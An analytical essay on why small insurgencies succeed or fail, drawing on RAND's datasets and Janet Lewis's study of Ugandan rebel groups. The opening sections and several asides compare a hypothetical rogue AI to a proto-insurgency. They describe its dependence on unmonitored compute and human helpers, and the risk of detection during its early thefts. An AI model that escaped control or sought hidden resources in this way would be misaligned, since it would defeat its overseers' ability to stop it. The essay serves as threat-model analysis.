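# Why small insurgencies grow or are suppressed, and what this suggests about a rogue AI

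## What counts as an insurgency, and why a rogue AI is compared to one

An insurgency is an organised armed campaign by a non-state group to overthrow a government, take a region or force a change of policy. Counterinsurgency is everything a government and its allies do to defeat one, from patrols and arrests to legal reform, economic aid and propaganda. Most insurgencies fail, but a minority have brought down governments many times their strength, and political scientists and military researchers have spent decades trying to work out why those few succeeded. A similar question now arises about whether an AI system that had escaped human control, with few resources of its own, could survive and grow.

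### Insurgency and its neighbours

Some definitions of insurgency are based on the rebels' aim and others on how they fight. *JP 3-24*, the US armed forces' counterinsurgency manual, defines it by aim, as any organised subversion and violence meant to seize or contest political control of a region. In *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003), the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin define it by method. They argue that rural guerrilla warfare can serve almost any political programme, so they call insurgency a "technology of military conflict", one that communists, Islamists and coca traffickers have all used. The definition by aim is wider, and includes wars that rebels fought with tanks.

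Insurgency is easiest to distinguish from conventional civil war and coups by how well armed each side was at the start. *International System and Technologies of Rebellion* (Kalyvas and Balcells 2010) sorts the civil wars of 1944 to 2004 this way. Where the state had a modern army and the rebels had light weapons, the rebels had to hide, raid and ambush, which is called insurgency or irregular war. Where both sides had artillery and armour, they fought a conventional civil war with front lines and sieges, as in Spain from 1936 to 1939. Where both were poorly armed, the result was a war between two weak forces, often while the state itself was collapsing. Where the rebels were better armed than the state, the result was a successful military coup rather than a civil war. Irregular wars made up 54 percent of the civil wars in the study. Their share was 66 percent during the Cold War and 26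 percent after 1991. Much of the record of insurgency therefore comes from years when two superpowers were handing out arms and training.

Terrorism is a tactic, political violence against people who are not combatants, and most insurgents use it at some point. According to the US Government's *Guide to the Analysis of Insurgency* (2012), insurgent groups differ from purely terrorist ones in that they want control of a population or a territory. Purely terrorist groups are rare. In *Say Terrorist, Think Insurgent*, Moghadam, Berger and Beliakova (2014) examined the 119 groups in a large terrorism database that had carried out at least six attacks between 2002 and 2012. On average, 32 percent of a group's attacks hit civilians, while about 45 percent hit soldiers, police or government targets. Only one group, UNITA in Angola, attacked civilians alone, and that is probably because the count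 starts in 2002, the last year of a war UNITA had fought since 1975. In 1987 its forces had fought armoured columns in one of Africa's largest land battles.

A proto-insurgency is a group that has begun to organise for an armed campaign but is still too small to threaten the state. It can be very small indeed. *Violent Politics* (2007), a history of guerrilla movements, puts the Greek wartime resistance at fifteen men when it formed, and the whole Viet Minh force in its first action against the French, in 1944, at thirty-four. Groups of that size could not fight as guerrillas, so they turned to terrorism first. To grow into an insurgency, Daniel Byman argues in RAND's *Understanding Proto-Insurgencies* (2007), such a group must build a political identity that matters to people, take up a cause with appeal beyond its own members, get the better of rival groups and find a sanctuary. (RAND is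 an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US military.)

A sanctuary is a place where insurgents can rest, train and organise out of the government's reach. It is voluntary if the host consents, involuntary if the host cannot stop them, and internal if it lies inside the contested country. A state sponsor is a foreign government that gives insurgents money, arms, training, territory or troops. Popular support is civilians' sympathy for the insurgents or their cause. Tangible support is what the insurgents actually obtain (recruits, money, supplies, intelligence, sanctuary). A group can have tangible support without much popular support because, according to the US Government guide, intimidation will make much of a population comply.

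### Why a rogue AI invites the comparison

A rogue AI is an AI system that runs and pursues aims outside the control of any human authorised to stop it. It might have copied itself off its developer's machines, or a thief might have set it running. Either way, it needs compute, the chips and data centres on which AI systems run, and an owner who learns what is running on their chips can cut the power. A rogue AI's prospects would therefore depend heavily on unmonitored compute, meaning compute whose owner or government does not know, or does not check, what runs on it. They would also depend on people willing to help, for instance by renting machines in their own names or replacing hardware that fails.

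A rogue AI on a few machines would be in roughly the position of a proto-insurgency. Insurgents begin much weaker than the government, and *JP 3-24* attributes their use of irregular means to their lack of resources. They have to survive before they can grow, and the US Government guide calls the period of the first attacks the most dangerous for them, because the attacks reveal a group that is still weak and organising. The AI would face companies and states that own most of the world's computing power, and its first thefts of money or compute could give it away in the same way. Both also rely on places and people they do not control. A guerrilla relies on a border valley and on villagers who might inform, and the AI would rely on a data centre and its staff. The likeness is partial because, unlike a guerrilla, a program can copy itself. Still, rebels have been in this position many times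 and rogue AIs have not, so it is worth knowing how good the evidence about rebels is.

### How RAND built its list of 89 insurgencies

Much of the numerical evidence comes from *How Insurgencies End* (2010), a study that Ben Connable and Martin Libicki wrote at RAND for the intelligence arm of the US Marine Corps. They started from Fearon and Laitin's list of civil wars between 1945 and 1999. To get on that list a conflict had to pass three tests:

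1. It set a state against an organised non-state group that wanted to take over the government, take power in a region or change policy by violence.
2. It killed at least 1,000 people in total, and at least 100 a year on average.
3. At least 100 people died on each side, including civilians whom the rebels attacked. This keeps out massacres of people who had no means of fighting back.

Other rules determined when one war ended and another began. A truce ended a war only if two years of peace followed. If a main party was defeated and the others fought on, Fearon and Laitin counted a new war, which is why their list has a second war in Somalia starting in 1991. Such decisions change the total. An August 2002 draft of their article counts 122 wars, while the version of the list that RAND used had 127.

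RAND dropped 51 of the 127 because they looked more like coups, civil disturbances or spontaneous uprisings. It added 11 conflicts that had passed 1,000 deaths after 1999, along with Namibia's independence war and the campaign of the Tupamaros, an urban guerrilla group in Uruguay. It also split one Philippine conflict into two and merged two Tibetan ones, leaving 89. RAND judged that 37 of these did not begin as proto-insurgencies because they were already large or fairly well organised at the outset.

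Almost half of the conflicts these choices excluded had lasted less than two years, so the list leans towards longer wars. It also includes some that were hardly guerrilla wars. RAND says this of Biafra's attempt to secede from Nigeria, and Kalyvas and Balcells class the wars in Abkhazia, Nagorno-Karabakh, Croatia and Bosnia as conventional. If anything, including them makes insurgents look more successful, because Kalyvas and Balcells report from preliminary work that governments win irregular wars more often than other kinds.

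RAND divided the 89 cases among its analysts and research assistants, most of whom already knew the region or the conflict, and surveyed them twice in 2006. The spring survey covered the two sides, including how many fighters the insurgents had at their peak, how competent they were, and whether they could have won an election where they were fighting. The autumn survey covered how the war ended, with mostly yes-or-no questions, such as whether a foreign state sponsored the insurgents and whether that support stopped. Only a few facts about each country, like income and terrain, came from reference works.

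Much of RAND's data is informed opinion. When little was known about a factor, RAND tended to rate it near the middle of the scale. The analysts also knew how the finished wars had turned out when they rated each side's competence, which made it hard to rate the winner as incompetent. Ratings can also become outdated. RAND's 2006 survey rated the Taliban as marginally competent, a judgement that RAND says it no longer accepted by the time of publication.

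### Who won, and out of how many

RAND gave each war one of four outcomes. A government loss means that insurgents overthrew the government, a region broke away in practice even if not in law, or, in some cases, insurgents won a dramatic political success short of either. A government victory means that the insurgents disappeared or gave up without getting much of what they wanted. A mixed outcome means that the war ended, usually in a settlement or stalemate, without either side getting all it wanted. All other wars are classed as inconclusive or ongoing.

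The distinctions between these codes are not always clear-cut. Britain defeated the Mau Mau rebellion in Kenya in the 1950s and then left in 1963, and RAND codes this as a government victory. East Timor gained independence from Indonesia, but largely through outside pressure, and RAND codes it as mixed. RAND lists Sri Lanka's war with the Tamil Tigers as ongoing because the coding dates from 2006, three years before the government won.

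A decided case is a conflict that ended in a clear win for one side, leaving out mixed and ongoing cases. Whether a win rate covers decided cases only, or mixed outcomes as well, can matter more than anything that happened in the wars. Take two invented regions with twenty finished insurgencies each:

| Invented region | Insurgents won | Government won | Mixed | Insurgent win rate, decided cases | Insurgent win rate, mixed outcomes included |
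|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 of 8 (50%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| South | 6 | 9 | 5 | 6 of 15 (40%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |

The northern insurgents did better on the first rate, and the southern ones did better on the second. Both rates are correct. The first measures which side tends to win when there is a winner, and the second measures how often insurgents won outright among all insurgencies that have ended.

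RAND includes wars with mixed outcomes in some of its win rates and leaves them out of others. Its figures on state sponsorship use only decided cases. For countries where the government shut some groups out of power to a high degree, it reports that insurgents won 18 of 43 wars, or 42 percent, a total that includes mixed outcomes. Among decided cases, they won 18 of 30, or 60 percent. Its figures on national income also include wars that were still going on. The sections below give rates with and without mixed outcomes wherever the two differ.

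### Three ways to misread the figures

A correlation is a pattern in which two things tend to occur together, whether or not one causes the other. RAND warns that its findings are correlations and not necessarily causes. Governments won 8 of 34 wars in the poorest countries on its list, those with incomes under $2,000 per person, and 7 of 16 in the richest group. Poverty itself may help rebels by making recruits cheap. But Fearon and Laitin, who found that civil wars also break out more often in poor countries, think low income matters mainly as a sign of weak police, armies and administration. If they are right, a government that grew richer without improving any of these would be little safer.

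RAND's analysts rated the government's strength as low or falling in 17 of the 26 wars that governments lost, against 7 of the 28 that they won. This pattern could reflect reverse causation, where the supposed effect is really the cause, because an insurgency that is winning drives out tax collectors and judges and so weakens the government. RAND recognized the problem and asked its analysts to rate a government's underlying strength, apart from the damage the war had done. It is doubtful that they could do this, because the category combines "low" with "falling".

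Selection bias is the distortion that arises when a dataset includes only cases that passed some test, such as a minimum number of deaths. Among RAND's decided cases, insurgents who fought for independence or majority rule won eight times and lost once, in Kenya. That record leaves out movements that the police broke up after a few arrests, because they never killed or lost enough people to be included. RAND acknowledges that their absence may skew its results.

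## How often rebel movements win

Of the 89 insurgencies RAND surveyed in 2006, governments had won 28, rebels had won 26, 19 had ended in a mixed outcome, and 16 were still going on. Rebels had therefore won 48 percent of the wars that one side won, and 36 percent of all the wars that had ended.

RAND also writes in the same study that governments prevail in the vast majority of internal conflicts. That may well be true of all armed groups, but it is not true of the wars on the list, which leaves out the groups that failed early. In the listed wars, rebels won about as often as they lost, however they started. Those who started small or unorganised won 17 wars and lost 19, while those who started large or organised won nine and lost nine. Mixed outcomes were more common for rebels who started large or organised, at 13 of their 31 finished wars, compared with 6 of 42 for the others.

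### Who gains from a long war

The median insurgency on the list lasted ten years. Wars that turned decisively at or just before that point typically took until about the sixteenth year to die down. These lengths depend on the start and end dates chosen for each war. RAND's second study, *Paths to Victory* (2013), dates the start of Fidel Castro's war in Cuba to 1956, while the 2010 study dates it to 1953. It also dates the end of the war in Malaya to 1955 instead of 1960.

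Rebels won sooner than governments did. Half of rebel victories came within eight years, while half of government victories took between ten and twelve. Governments therefore won a somewhat larger share of long wars. They won 28 of the 54 decided cases overall, 17 of the 30 that lasted more than ten years, and 7 of the 10 that lasted more than twenty. RAND calls the relationship weak, and if rebels had won two more of the ten longest wars, each side would have won five. A longer war may not itself help governments much. Rebels strong enough to win tend to do so early, so the movements still fighting after twenty years tend to be weaker.

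Even so, governments beat 28 of the movements on RAND's list, all of which had survived their first phase, at least in the sense that their wars had killed a thousand people. This counts against an old belief that rebels win by holding out. RAND quotes Mao Zedong as seeing "very little hope of destroying a revolutionary guerrilla movement" once it has survived its first phase and won the sympathy of a significant part of the population, perhaps 15 to 25 percent. The words are probably not Mao's and appear to come from the introduction by Samuel Griffith, the American marine officer who translated his book.

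The claim's second condition is popular support. RAND's analysts rated how popular the rebels were in the area where they fought, and the highly popular ones won 15 wars and lost 12. Among these, rebels seeking secession or regional autonomy won five and lost ten, while those with any other aim won ten and lost two. So the claim is close to true for a movement with support across the country, but it fails for one whose supporters live in a single region, because the rest of the country can outnumber them. The Tamil Tigers kept the loyalty of a large share of Sri Lanka's Tamils, who are about 15 percent of the population, but the army still destroyed them. Hindsight may have biased the popularity ratings, as well as those of competence.

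Neither side can easily tell how close it is to the end. RAND draws on Gordon McCormick and colleagues, who found that governments decay faster and faster as defeat approaches, while losing rebels fade more and more slowly. In Cuba, a prediction based on troop numbers in June 1958 would have been badly wrong. That summer the dictator Fulgencio Batista, who had an army of 30,000 to 40,000, launched an offensive against perhaps 300 full-time guerrillas. It failed, soldiers began to desert or change sides, and Batista had lost by the end of the year.

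### What the rebels were fighting for

The rebels' aim made more difference to the result than the length of the war did. RAND sorted its wars into five groups by aim:

| Rebels' main aim | Rebels won | Government won | Mixed | Ongoing in 2006 | Rebel win rate, decided cases | Rebel win rate, mixed outcomes included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence or majority rule | 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 89% | 89% |
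| Overthrow of the government | 6 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 55% | 32% |
| A Marxist state | 5 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 42% | 33% |
| An Islamist state | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 33% | 25% |
| Secession or autonomy | 6 | 13 | 7 | 7 | 32% | 23% |
| All wars | 26 | 28 | 19 | 16 | 48% | 36% |

(RAND's own table by aim has one more rebel win and one fewer ongoing war than its totals. A second table in the study indicates that the slip is in the row for overthrow, and the figures above correct it.)

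Wars for independence or majority rule are a separate category, which includes the wars against Portugal in Angola, Mozambique and Guinea-Bissau, and the wars against white minority rule in Zimbabwe, Namibia and South Africa. RAND attributes the rebels' success to a postwar political climate that favored them. It probably also helped that a colonial power could survive losing the war. France had largely defeated the Algerian rebels militarily by the end of the 1950s, but Algeria still became independent in 1962.

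Excluding this group, rebels won 18 of 45 decided cases, or 40 percent. Counting mixed outcomes as well, they won 18 of 64, or 28 percent. These lower figures are the better guide to the present, because few colonies are left and a government defending its own capital has nowhere to withdraw to. Governments facing a rogue AI would also have nowhere to withdraw to.

Secessionists had the worst record of any large group, and most of their six wins had unusual causes. The Indian army backed Bangladesh, NATO backed Kosovo, and Russian troops backed the breakaway region of Moldova. Eritrea and Somaliland each broke away while several rebel movements were overthrowing the central government. Southern Sudan had only been promised a referendum when RAND coded its war, and it became independent in 2011.

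The rebels' aim also affects whether a war can end in a compromise. Of the 19 mixed outcomes, 15 came from wars over secession or over who should hold power, where the government can grant autonomy or share ministries with the rebels. Compromise is harder when the rebels are fighting to end colonial rule or to set up a Marxist state.

### Why other counts give other rates

Other studies have counted different things and found very different rates. Seth Jones and Martin Libicki's *How Terrorist Groups End* (RAND, 2008) traced 648 terrorist groups active at some point between 1968 and 2006. By 2006, 244 were still active, 136 had splintered and 268 had ended. Of the groups that ended, 43 percent made peace and joined ordinary politics, 40 percent were defeated by police and intelligence services, 7 percent were defeated by military force, and 10 percent won. About 27 groups therefore won, or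 4 percent of the 648.

Much of the gap between this 10 percent and RAND's 36 percent comes from which groups were counted. Jones and Libicki used a database of terrorist incidents that had no thousand-death minimum, so they counted many small groups that RAND's list of wars leaves out. Groups with more than 10,000 members won over a quarter of the time, while groups with fewer than 1,000 rarely won. The results for groups that had become involved in an insurgency were closer to those for wars. Nearly half of these groups settled with the government, 25 percent won, and armies defeated 19 percent.

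If one treats joining politics as a mixed outcome, the two studies can go side by side:

| What the study counted | Rebel win rate, decided cases | Rebel win rate, mixed outcomes included |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, all wars | 48% | 36% |
| RAND, without independence and majority rule | 40% | 28% |
| Jones and Libicki, groups involved in an insurgency | about 50% | 25% |
| Jones and Libicki, all groups that ended | about 18% | 10% |

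A rogue AI on a few rented machines would be more like the groups in the bottom row than the armies in the top row. The higher rates are for movements that had already grown.

The win rate also depends on whether one counts wars or groups. Counting groups tends to give a lower rate, even for the same fighting, because several groups may fight in one war and often only one of them takes power. In July 1958, for example, the other Cuban rebel groups agreed to support Castro. A list of wars records Cuba as one rebel win, while a list of groups would record one winner and several groups that merged into it.

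The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), the main academic source of figures on armed conflict, divides wars differently, into episodes. An episode is an unbroken run of years in each of which the conflict kills at least 25 people. In UCDP's data on endings, the latest version of which dates from 2024, an episode can end in a peace agreement, a ceasefire, a victory or "no or low activity", which means that the killing dropped below the threshold although nobody had won or signed anything. Between 1946 and 2005, armed conflicts ended in such unclear circumstances more often than in victory or a peace agreement. A group that goes quiet for two years and then returns adds an extra episode without a winner, so the share of episodes with a winner will be smaller than the share of wars with one.

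UCDP can record two different endings for the same fighting, because it publishes one file on whole conflicts and another on pairings of a government with a single rebel group. If a government defeats one group and the violence from a second group dies down in the same year, the whole conflict counts as a victory under UCDP's codebook, while the pairing with the second group counts as low activity.

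*Paths to Victory* covers all 71 insurgencies that ended between 1944 and 2010 and treats 59 of them as its core cases. RAND included British wars in Palestine and Cyprus and two wars in Oman, none of which are on the 2010 list. It left out unfinished wars, so it did not have to guess how any would end. It lists Sri Lanka's war as ending in 2009. But the list also omits wars that neither side can finish, like the one in Kashmir, so a win rate drawn from it would make insurgency look more decisive than it is.

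How often rebels win also depends on the period. *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), by the political scientists Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson, covers 286 insurgencies since 1800. States routinely beat insurgents in the nineteenth century, but became less and less likely to do so over the twentieth. Lyall and Wilson argue that this is mostly because armies mechanised after the First World War, and a mechanised army is organised in a way that makes it hard for soldiers to learn from local people who the rebels are.

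RAND, by contrast, found no trend since 1945 in how often governments won or lost, but mixed outcomes became more common. They make up about one in ten of the finished wars that began before 1966, and more than four in ten of those that began between 1976 and 1995. A difference in definitions helps reconcile the two findings. Lyall and Wilson count a government as successful only if it avoided meeting even some of the rebels' demands, so additional settlements lower the success rate by their measure but don't appear in RAND's tally of wins and losses. The argument about vehicles is harder to judge, because many of the states that lost in the twentieth century were both mechanised and colonial powers that could go home. A trend over time cannot separate the effects of the two.

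### RAND's forecast for sixteen unfinished wars

RAND also tried to predict how the 16 ongoing wars would end. It used a regression, a method that gives each factor a weight so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to the known results. It scored the 73 finished wars as 3 for a government victory, 2 for a mixed outcome and 0 for a rebel victory. The 11 factors included the rebels' aim, their use of terror, their sanctuaries and foreign sponsors, and the type, strength and popularity of the government.

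A war's score starts at 3.12. It falls by 1.07 if the rebels want independence or majority rule, and by 0.86 if the government is a democracy in name only. It falls by 1.18 if a foreign state still backs the rebels and by 0.59 if none ever did, but does not fall if they had a foreign backer and lost it. Together the variables accounted for 61 percent of the variation in results, or 53 percent after a correction for the number of variables. Only the weights for foreign sponsors and terror were statistically significant. RAND called the results suggestive rather than definitive.

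The scores sorted the finished wars well:

| Score | Government won | Mixed | Rebels won | Ongoing in 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.20 or more | 22 | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| 1.18 to 2.20 | 6 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Below 1.18 | 0 | 3 | 21 | 0 |

From this, RAND concluded that governments were likely to win 14 of the ongoing wars and have to settle two. This was optimistic, because governments had won only 22 of the 28 finished wars in the top band of RAND's own table. At that rate, they would win 11 of the 14, and the other three would have mixed outcomes.

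The next table uses RAND's categories to classify the outcomes of the 16 wars as of the end of 2025. Some of these classifications are open to dispute.

| War | Later events | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sri Lanka | The army destroyed the Tamil Tigers in May 2009 | Government win |
| Chechnya | Russia declared its operation over in 2009, with a loyal strongman in charge | Government win |
| Uganda (Lord's Resistance Army, LRA) | The group left Uganda by 2006 and shrank to a remnant in neighbouring countries | Government win |
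| Iraq | Islamic State took Mosul in 2014; the government declared victory in December 2017 | Government win |
| Colombia (FARC) | Peace agreement in 2016; most fighters disarmed, and some factions fought on | Mixed |
| Niger Delta | Amnesty in 2009, with payments to former fighters | Mixed |
| Ivory Coast | A peace deal in 2007 made the rebel leader prime minister | Mixed |
| Darfur | Several rebel groups signed a peace deal in 2020; a new war began in 2023 | Mixed |
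| Afghanistan | The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021 | Rebel win |
| India (Naxalites) | Security forces killed the movement's leader in May 2025, and senior members surrendered | Unfinished, near defeat |
| Philippines (New People's Army, NPA) | Much weakened, with no settlement | Unfinished |
| Northeast India | Some groups signed accords; others fought on | Unfinished |
| Kashmir | India ended the region's autonomy in 2019; attacks continued | Unfinished |
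| Somalia | The Islamist group al-Shabaab still held large rural areas | Unfinished |
| Israel | The uprising faded around 2005; Hamas seized Gaza in 2007 and attacked Israel in October 2023 | Unfinished |
| South Thailand | Talks since 2013 without a settlement | Unfinished |

Almost two decades after the forecast, nine of the 16 wars had ended. Governments won four, rebels won one, and four had mixed outcomes. Ivory Coast and Darfur are the hardest to classify. In Ivory Coast, former rebels helped drive out the president in 2011, after a disputed election. Under the rule that Fearon and Laitin used, this was a new war, because more than two years of peace had followed the 2007 deal. Without that rule, it could count as a rebel victory.

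Read as a prediction of 14 government victories and two settlements, RAND's forecast has already failed. Governments did not win five of the finished wars, and RAND had expected them to win at least three of those five (it did not name the two wars in its middle band). The bands have been more accurate than the headline prediction, because they implied about three exceptions. The seven unfinished wars could still improve or worsen the forecast's record. If the Naxalites and the New People's Army are beaten, governments will have won six of the eleven finished wars.

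Afghanistan is the model's most instructive wrong prediction. RAND left out every variable about foreign troops on the government's side, because such troops had taken part in only 21 of the wars. The model therefore could not account for the Afghan government's dependence on foreign troops. That government collapsed in August 2021 as the last American forces were leaving.

The way RAND coded foreign sponsors is another weakness. RAND gave a war the value most favourable to the government if the rebels' sponsor withdrew before the end, which analysts can't know while a war is still in progress. That makes the model better at sorting past wars than at predicting new ones. The model also had an advantage with the 16 wars, because its heaviest single weight against governments was for wars over independence or majority rule, and only one of the 16 was of that kind.

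The model also could not predict that a war would continue, because RAND fitted it only to finished wars. Nine of the 16 wars had already lasted more than ten years by 2006, so they were probably harder to end than most. RAND noted that the most likely alternative to a mixed outcome is often more fighting, which describes northeast India, Kashmir and south Thailand fairly well.

RAND made a separate forecast for Sri Lanka in mid-2009, as the army was defeating the Tamil Tigers. It thought the most likely outcome was another five to ten years of negotiations, amnesties and at least one violent splinter group. None of that happened, and the Tigers have not returned. In Iraq, by contrast, the insurgents looked largely beaten by 2011, but three years later their successors held the country's second-largest city. The model's forecast for Iraq would therefore have looked right in 2011 and probably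 wrong in 2014.

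## Why most armed groups fail before they become a threat

A small start looks like no handicap in RAND's data:

| How the insurgency began | Rebels won | Government won | Mixed | Ongoing in 2006 | Rebel win rate, decided cases | Rebel win rate, mixed outcomes included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small or unorganised | 17 | 19 | 6 | 9 | 47% | 40% |
| Large or organised | 9 | 9 | 13 | 7 | 50% | 29% |

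(The rows add up to 51 and 38 wars, although RAND's text gives 52 and 37.)

A few conspirators seem unlikely to have as good a chance as a movement that begins with an army, although the evidence, taken at face value, suggests they do. The groups that started large included Biafra's rebels, whose leader already governed the region, and UNITA, which had fought in an earlier war.

The table is misleading because its top row leaves out every small group that disappeared before its war had killed a thousand people, a selection bias that RAND acknowledges.

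The 51 conflicts that RAND dropped from its source list do not fill this gap because, although many were short, all of them had also passed the thousand-death test. Rebels won several of them quickly, as in Costa Rica in 1948 and Bolivia in 1952. The 51 also include the war fought by Yoweri Museveni's National Resistance Army, which began with 26 men and took power in Uganda in January 1986. RAND's exclusions therefore removed some successes along with the failures, and the groups that died in their first months were on neither the source list nor RAND's.

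### Sixteen rebel groups in Uganda

After Museveni took power, other groups took up arms against his government. The political scientist Janet Lewis tried to find all of them, including those that left almost no trace, and reported the results in *How Insurgency Begins* (2020). Uganda suited the project because its amnesty law covers former rebels who renounce violence, so they could talk about what they had done. Lewis spent about 14 months there between 2009 and 2011. She worked from the files of the government's Amnesty Commission, a complete set of Ugandan newspaper articles on armed conflict from 1986 to 2002, and more than 230 interviews with former rebels, the officers who had fought them, officials and villagers.

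Lewis found sixteen groups that had a command structure and had attacked the state or made explicit plans to. All sixteen said they wanted to take over the central government. She called a group viable if it kept a base in the country for at least three months with at least 100 troops, which is a low bar for rebels hoping to overthrow a president. Her results do not depend on those exact cut-offs, according to *Ethnic Grievances or Ethnic Networks?* (2014), which she wrote with the political scientist Jennifer Larson.

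Four of the sixteen groups were viable: the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), the Holy Spirit Movement, the Uganda People's Army and the Allied Democratic Forces (ADF). The army destroyed the other twelve or drove them across a border before any had held a base in Uganda for more than a month or two. *Initiating Insurgency*, a project poster Lewis made as a doctoral student, reverses these numbers, giving twelve viable groups and four failures. The poster must be wrong, because the book names the four viable groups. *Kinship and insurgency*, Christopher Merriman's account of a talk Lewis gave in 2020, agrees with the book.

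Most of these groups do not appear in the standard datasets. Of the sixteen, the Correlates of War project, a long-running academic list of wars, includes only the LRA, and it dates that group's war to 1993, five years after the group formed. UCDP's conflict list includes seven, and RAND's includes two, the LRA and the ADF. In ten leading journals, Lewis found 189 statistical articles on how internal conflicts start or recur, of which 147 relied on one of four datasets that leave out groups like these.

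Larson and Lewis tested terrain, distance to a border, poverty, exclusion from government, ethnic mix and other factors, and none predicted where a rebellion would begin. With only sixteen launches, their test could have missed a moderate effect. But they did find that the areas where groups became viable were less ethnically diverse, on average, than the areas where they failed. The chance that two people picked at random from an area belong to different ethnic groups, a standard measure of diversity, averaged 0.20 where groups became viable and 0.47 where they failed.

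If diversity made no difference, a gap that large in the predicted direction would occur about three times in a hundred. Counting gaps in either direction raises that to roughly six in a hundred, and with only four successes, this evidence is weaker than it sounds. Lewis reports in her chapter on civilians that only groups formed in homogeneous areas became viable. It is less clear whether any group failed in such an area, and Merriman's account of the talk is inconsistent on this point.

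### Rumours and secrets

Lewis's explanation begins with how easy a new group is to destroy. It has a few people and a few guns, and even a weak army can finish it off once it knows who they are and where they sleep. People living nearby often know both. What the rebels need from them first is silence, more than food or recruits, and a handful of informers can end the rebellion. (Informing once a war is under way is a different matter, and a later section deals with it.)

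This helps explain why groups that later became notorious for cruelty often began by being friendly. The LRA, which later abducted some 25,000 children, first tried to win villagers over with songs and conversation. New rebels also have few ways to find out who has informed on them, so villagers have little reason to fear their threats. Lewis argues that new rebels look for small, easy victories over government forces and spread boastful stories that villagers cannot check. Governments are also often slow to react. Lewis and Rangazas argue in *Perspectives on Politics* that the early violence of rebels and bandits looks much the same, so states struggle to tell which of them is a threat.

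Why should ethnically homogeneous areas keep secrets better? Larson and Lewis answer with a mathematical model, a version of which they published in 2018 as *Rumors, Kinship Networks, and Rebel Group Formation*. It works as follows:

1. Villagers deal with one another in pairs, day after day, and can cooperate or cheat. News of cheating spreads as gossip along ties of trust, and anyone who hears it refuses to cooperate with the cheat for a set number of meetings.
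2. Rebels arrive and give a flattering account of themselves to one villager they trust. The account spreads along the same ties and loses some of its force with each retelling.
3. The government asks every villager separately about the rebels and offers a reward for information.
4. An informer's close contacts find out and pass the news on. Villagers who have heard the rebels' account then treat the informer as they would treat a cheat.

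In simplified form, a villager keeps quiet if

reward ≤ cost of being shunned + (benefit expected from a rebel victory × drop in the rebels' chances if this villager talks)

The last term is often small, because other people may talk anyway. A villager who would like the rebels to win can still prefer to take the money and rely on everyone else's silence. Then only the fear of being shunned keeps the villager from informing, and that fear depends on how many people would find out.

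The rumour and the punishment both weaken with social distance from the rebels. Suppose a story keeps four fifths of its force each time someone repeats it. A villager three links from the rebels' contact hears it at about half strength (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51), and a villager six links away at about a quarter. A villager with no link never hears the story, expects nothing from a rebel victory, and has no friends who would object to informing. Where a population is split into groups with few ties between them, everyone outside the rebels' group will inform for the reward.

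The link to ethnicity comes from marriage and migration. In much of rural Africa, people must marry outside their clan but are expected to marry within their ethnic group. Over generations, this ties clans together across dozens of miles. Mixed areas often grew up along migration routes, where families from several peoples settled in small clusters and rarely intermarried. Lewis tested part of this explanation with an experiment in two villages, and Merriman reports that news travelled eight times more widely in the homogeneous one. The result is consistent with the explanation, but two villages are a small sample.

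Larson and Lewis also compared two groups that started in eastern Uganda in 1987. The Uganda People's Army held at least two bases and fought until 1992. Fight Obote Back Again (FOBA), which wanted to restore the deposed president Milton Obote, never became viable. Larson and Lewis chose this pair because the groups' home areas were alike in terrain, wealth, distance to a border and state strength, but differed in ethnic mix.

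The Uganda People's Army and FOBA are not a perfect match. The Iteso, who formed the basis of the Uganda People's Army, were about 6 percent of Uganda's population and held 3.2 percent of cabinet seats. The two peoples who supplied much of FOBA's early leadership were 1.1 and 1.5 percent of the population, and Larson and Lewis put their share of seats at 3.2 percent too, so the Iteso had more reason to feel shut out. The two rebel groups also had different aims, and Merriman suspects that fighting for Obote's return affected how local people saw FOBA.

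### Did grievances keep the secrets?

Helen Epstein's *The Truth About Museveni's Crimes* (2021), a hostile review of Lewis's book, gives a different account of Uganda. According to Epstein, Museveni's soldiers behaved fairly well in the south but looted, tortured and killed in the north and east, home of the Acholi, Langi and Iteso, who had filled the army and police under earlier governments. Nathan Opolot, a former officer in Museveni's army, told the International Criminal Court that the eastern rebellion began after soldiers attacked villages, and that elders then told the young men to defend them. Larson and Lewis argue that grievances in the east mostly came after the fighting had started.

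If Epstein is right, the correlation between homogeneity and survival may have another cause. The Holy Spirit Movement and the LRA arose among the Acholi, and the Uganda People's Army among the Iteso. Three of the four viable groups therefore came from the peoples she describes as the army's main victims. Villagers who feared the soldiers had good reason not to talk to them, whether or not they shared kinship ties with the rebels. The same regions had many former soldiers who knew how to fight.

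Epstein also doubts the interviews. Many of the former rebels Lewis met had accepted government posts as part of their surrender, and they could have lost those posts, or worse, for blaming the army. This is a serious objection to using the interviews as evidence of motives. It matters much less for the count of sixteen groups and four survivors, since officers, villagers and newspapers could all help establish whether a group held a base for three months.

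The political scientist Daniel Douek, who otherwise admires the book, makes a related criticism in his 2024 review. He is not convinced that ethnicity matters only as a channel for news, because shared memories and traditions also bind people to rebels from their own community. Kinship and grievance could easily have worked together in Uganda, and four surviving groups are too few to separate their effects.

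### A rough correction to the win rate

To win from a small start, a group has to survive its first months and then win the war that follows. RAND's figures measure only the second step. Lewis's count offers a rough value for the first:

4/16 (groups that became viable) × 17/42 (small starters that won, mixed outcomes included) = 0.25 × 0.40 ≈ 0.10

By this calculation, a group that starts small wins about 10 percent of the time rather than 40 percent. Using only RAND's decided cases (17 of 36), the figure is 12 percent.

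These figures are only illustrative, because the two studies cover different populations. A group can be viable with a hundred fighters who hold a camp for three months, which is far short of a war with a thousand deaths, and many viable groups never reach that scale. Only two of Lewis's sixteen groups are on RAND's list, and using 2/16 instead of 4/16 lowers the result to 5 percent. RAND also counted wars, in which several groups may share a victory, while Lewis counted groups. RAND's wars span the world since 1945 and include anti-colonial wars, which rebels nearly always won. Lewis's groups all fought one government, whose leader had himself been a successful rebel.

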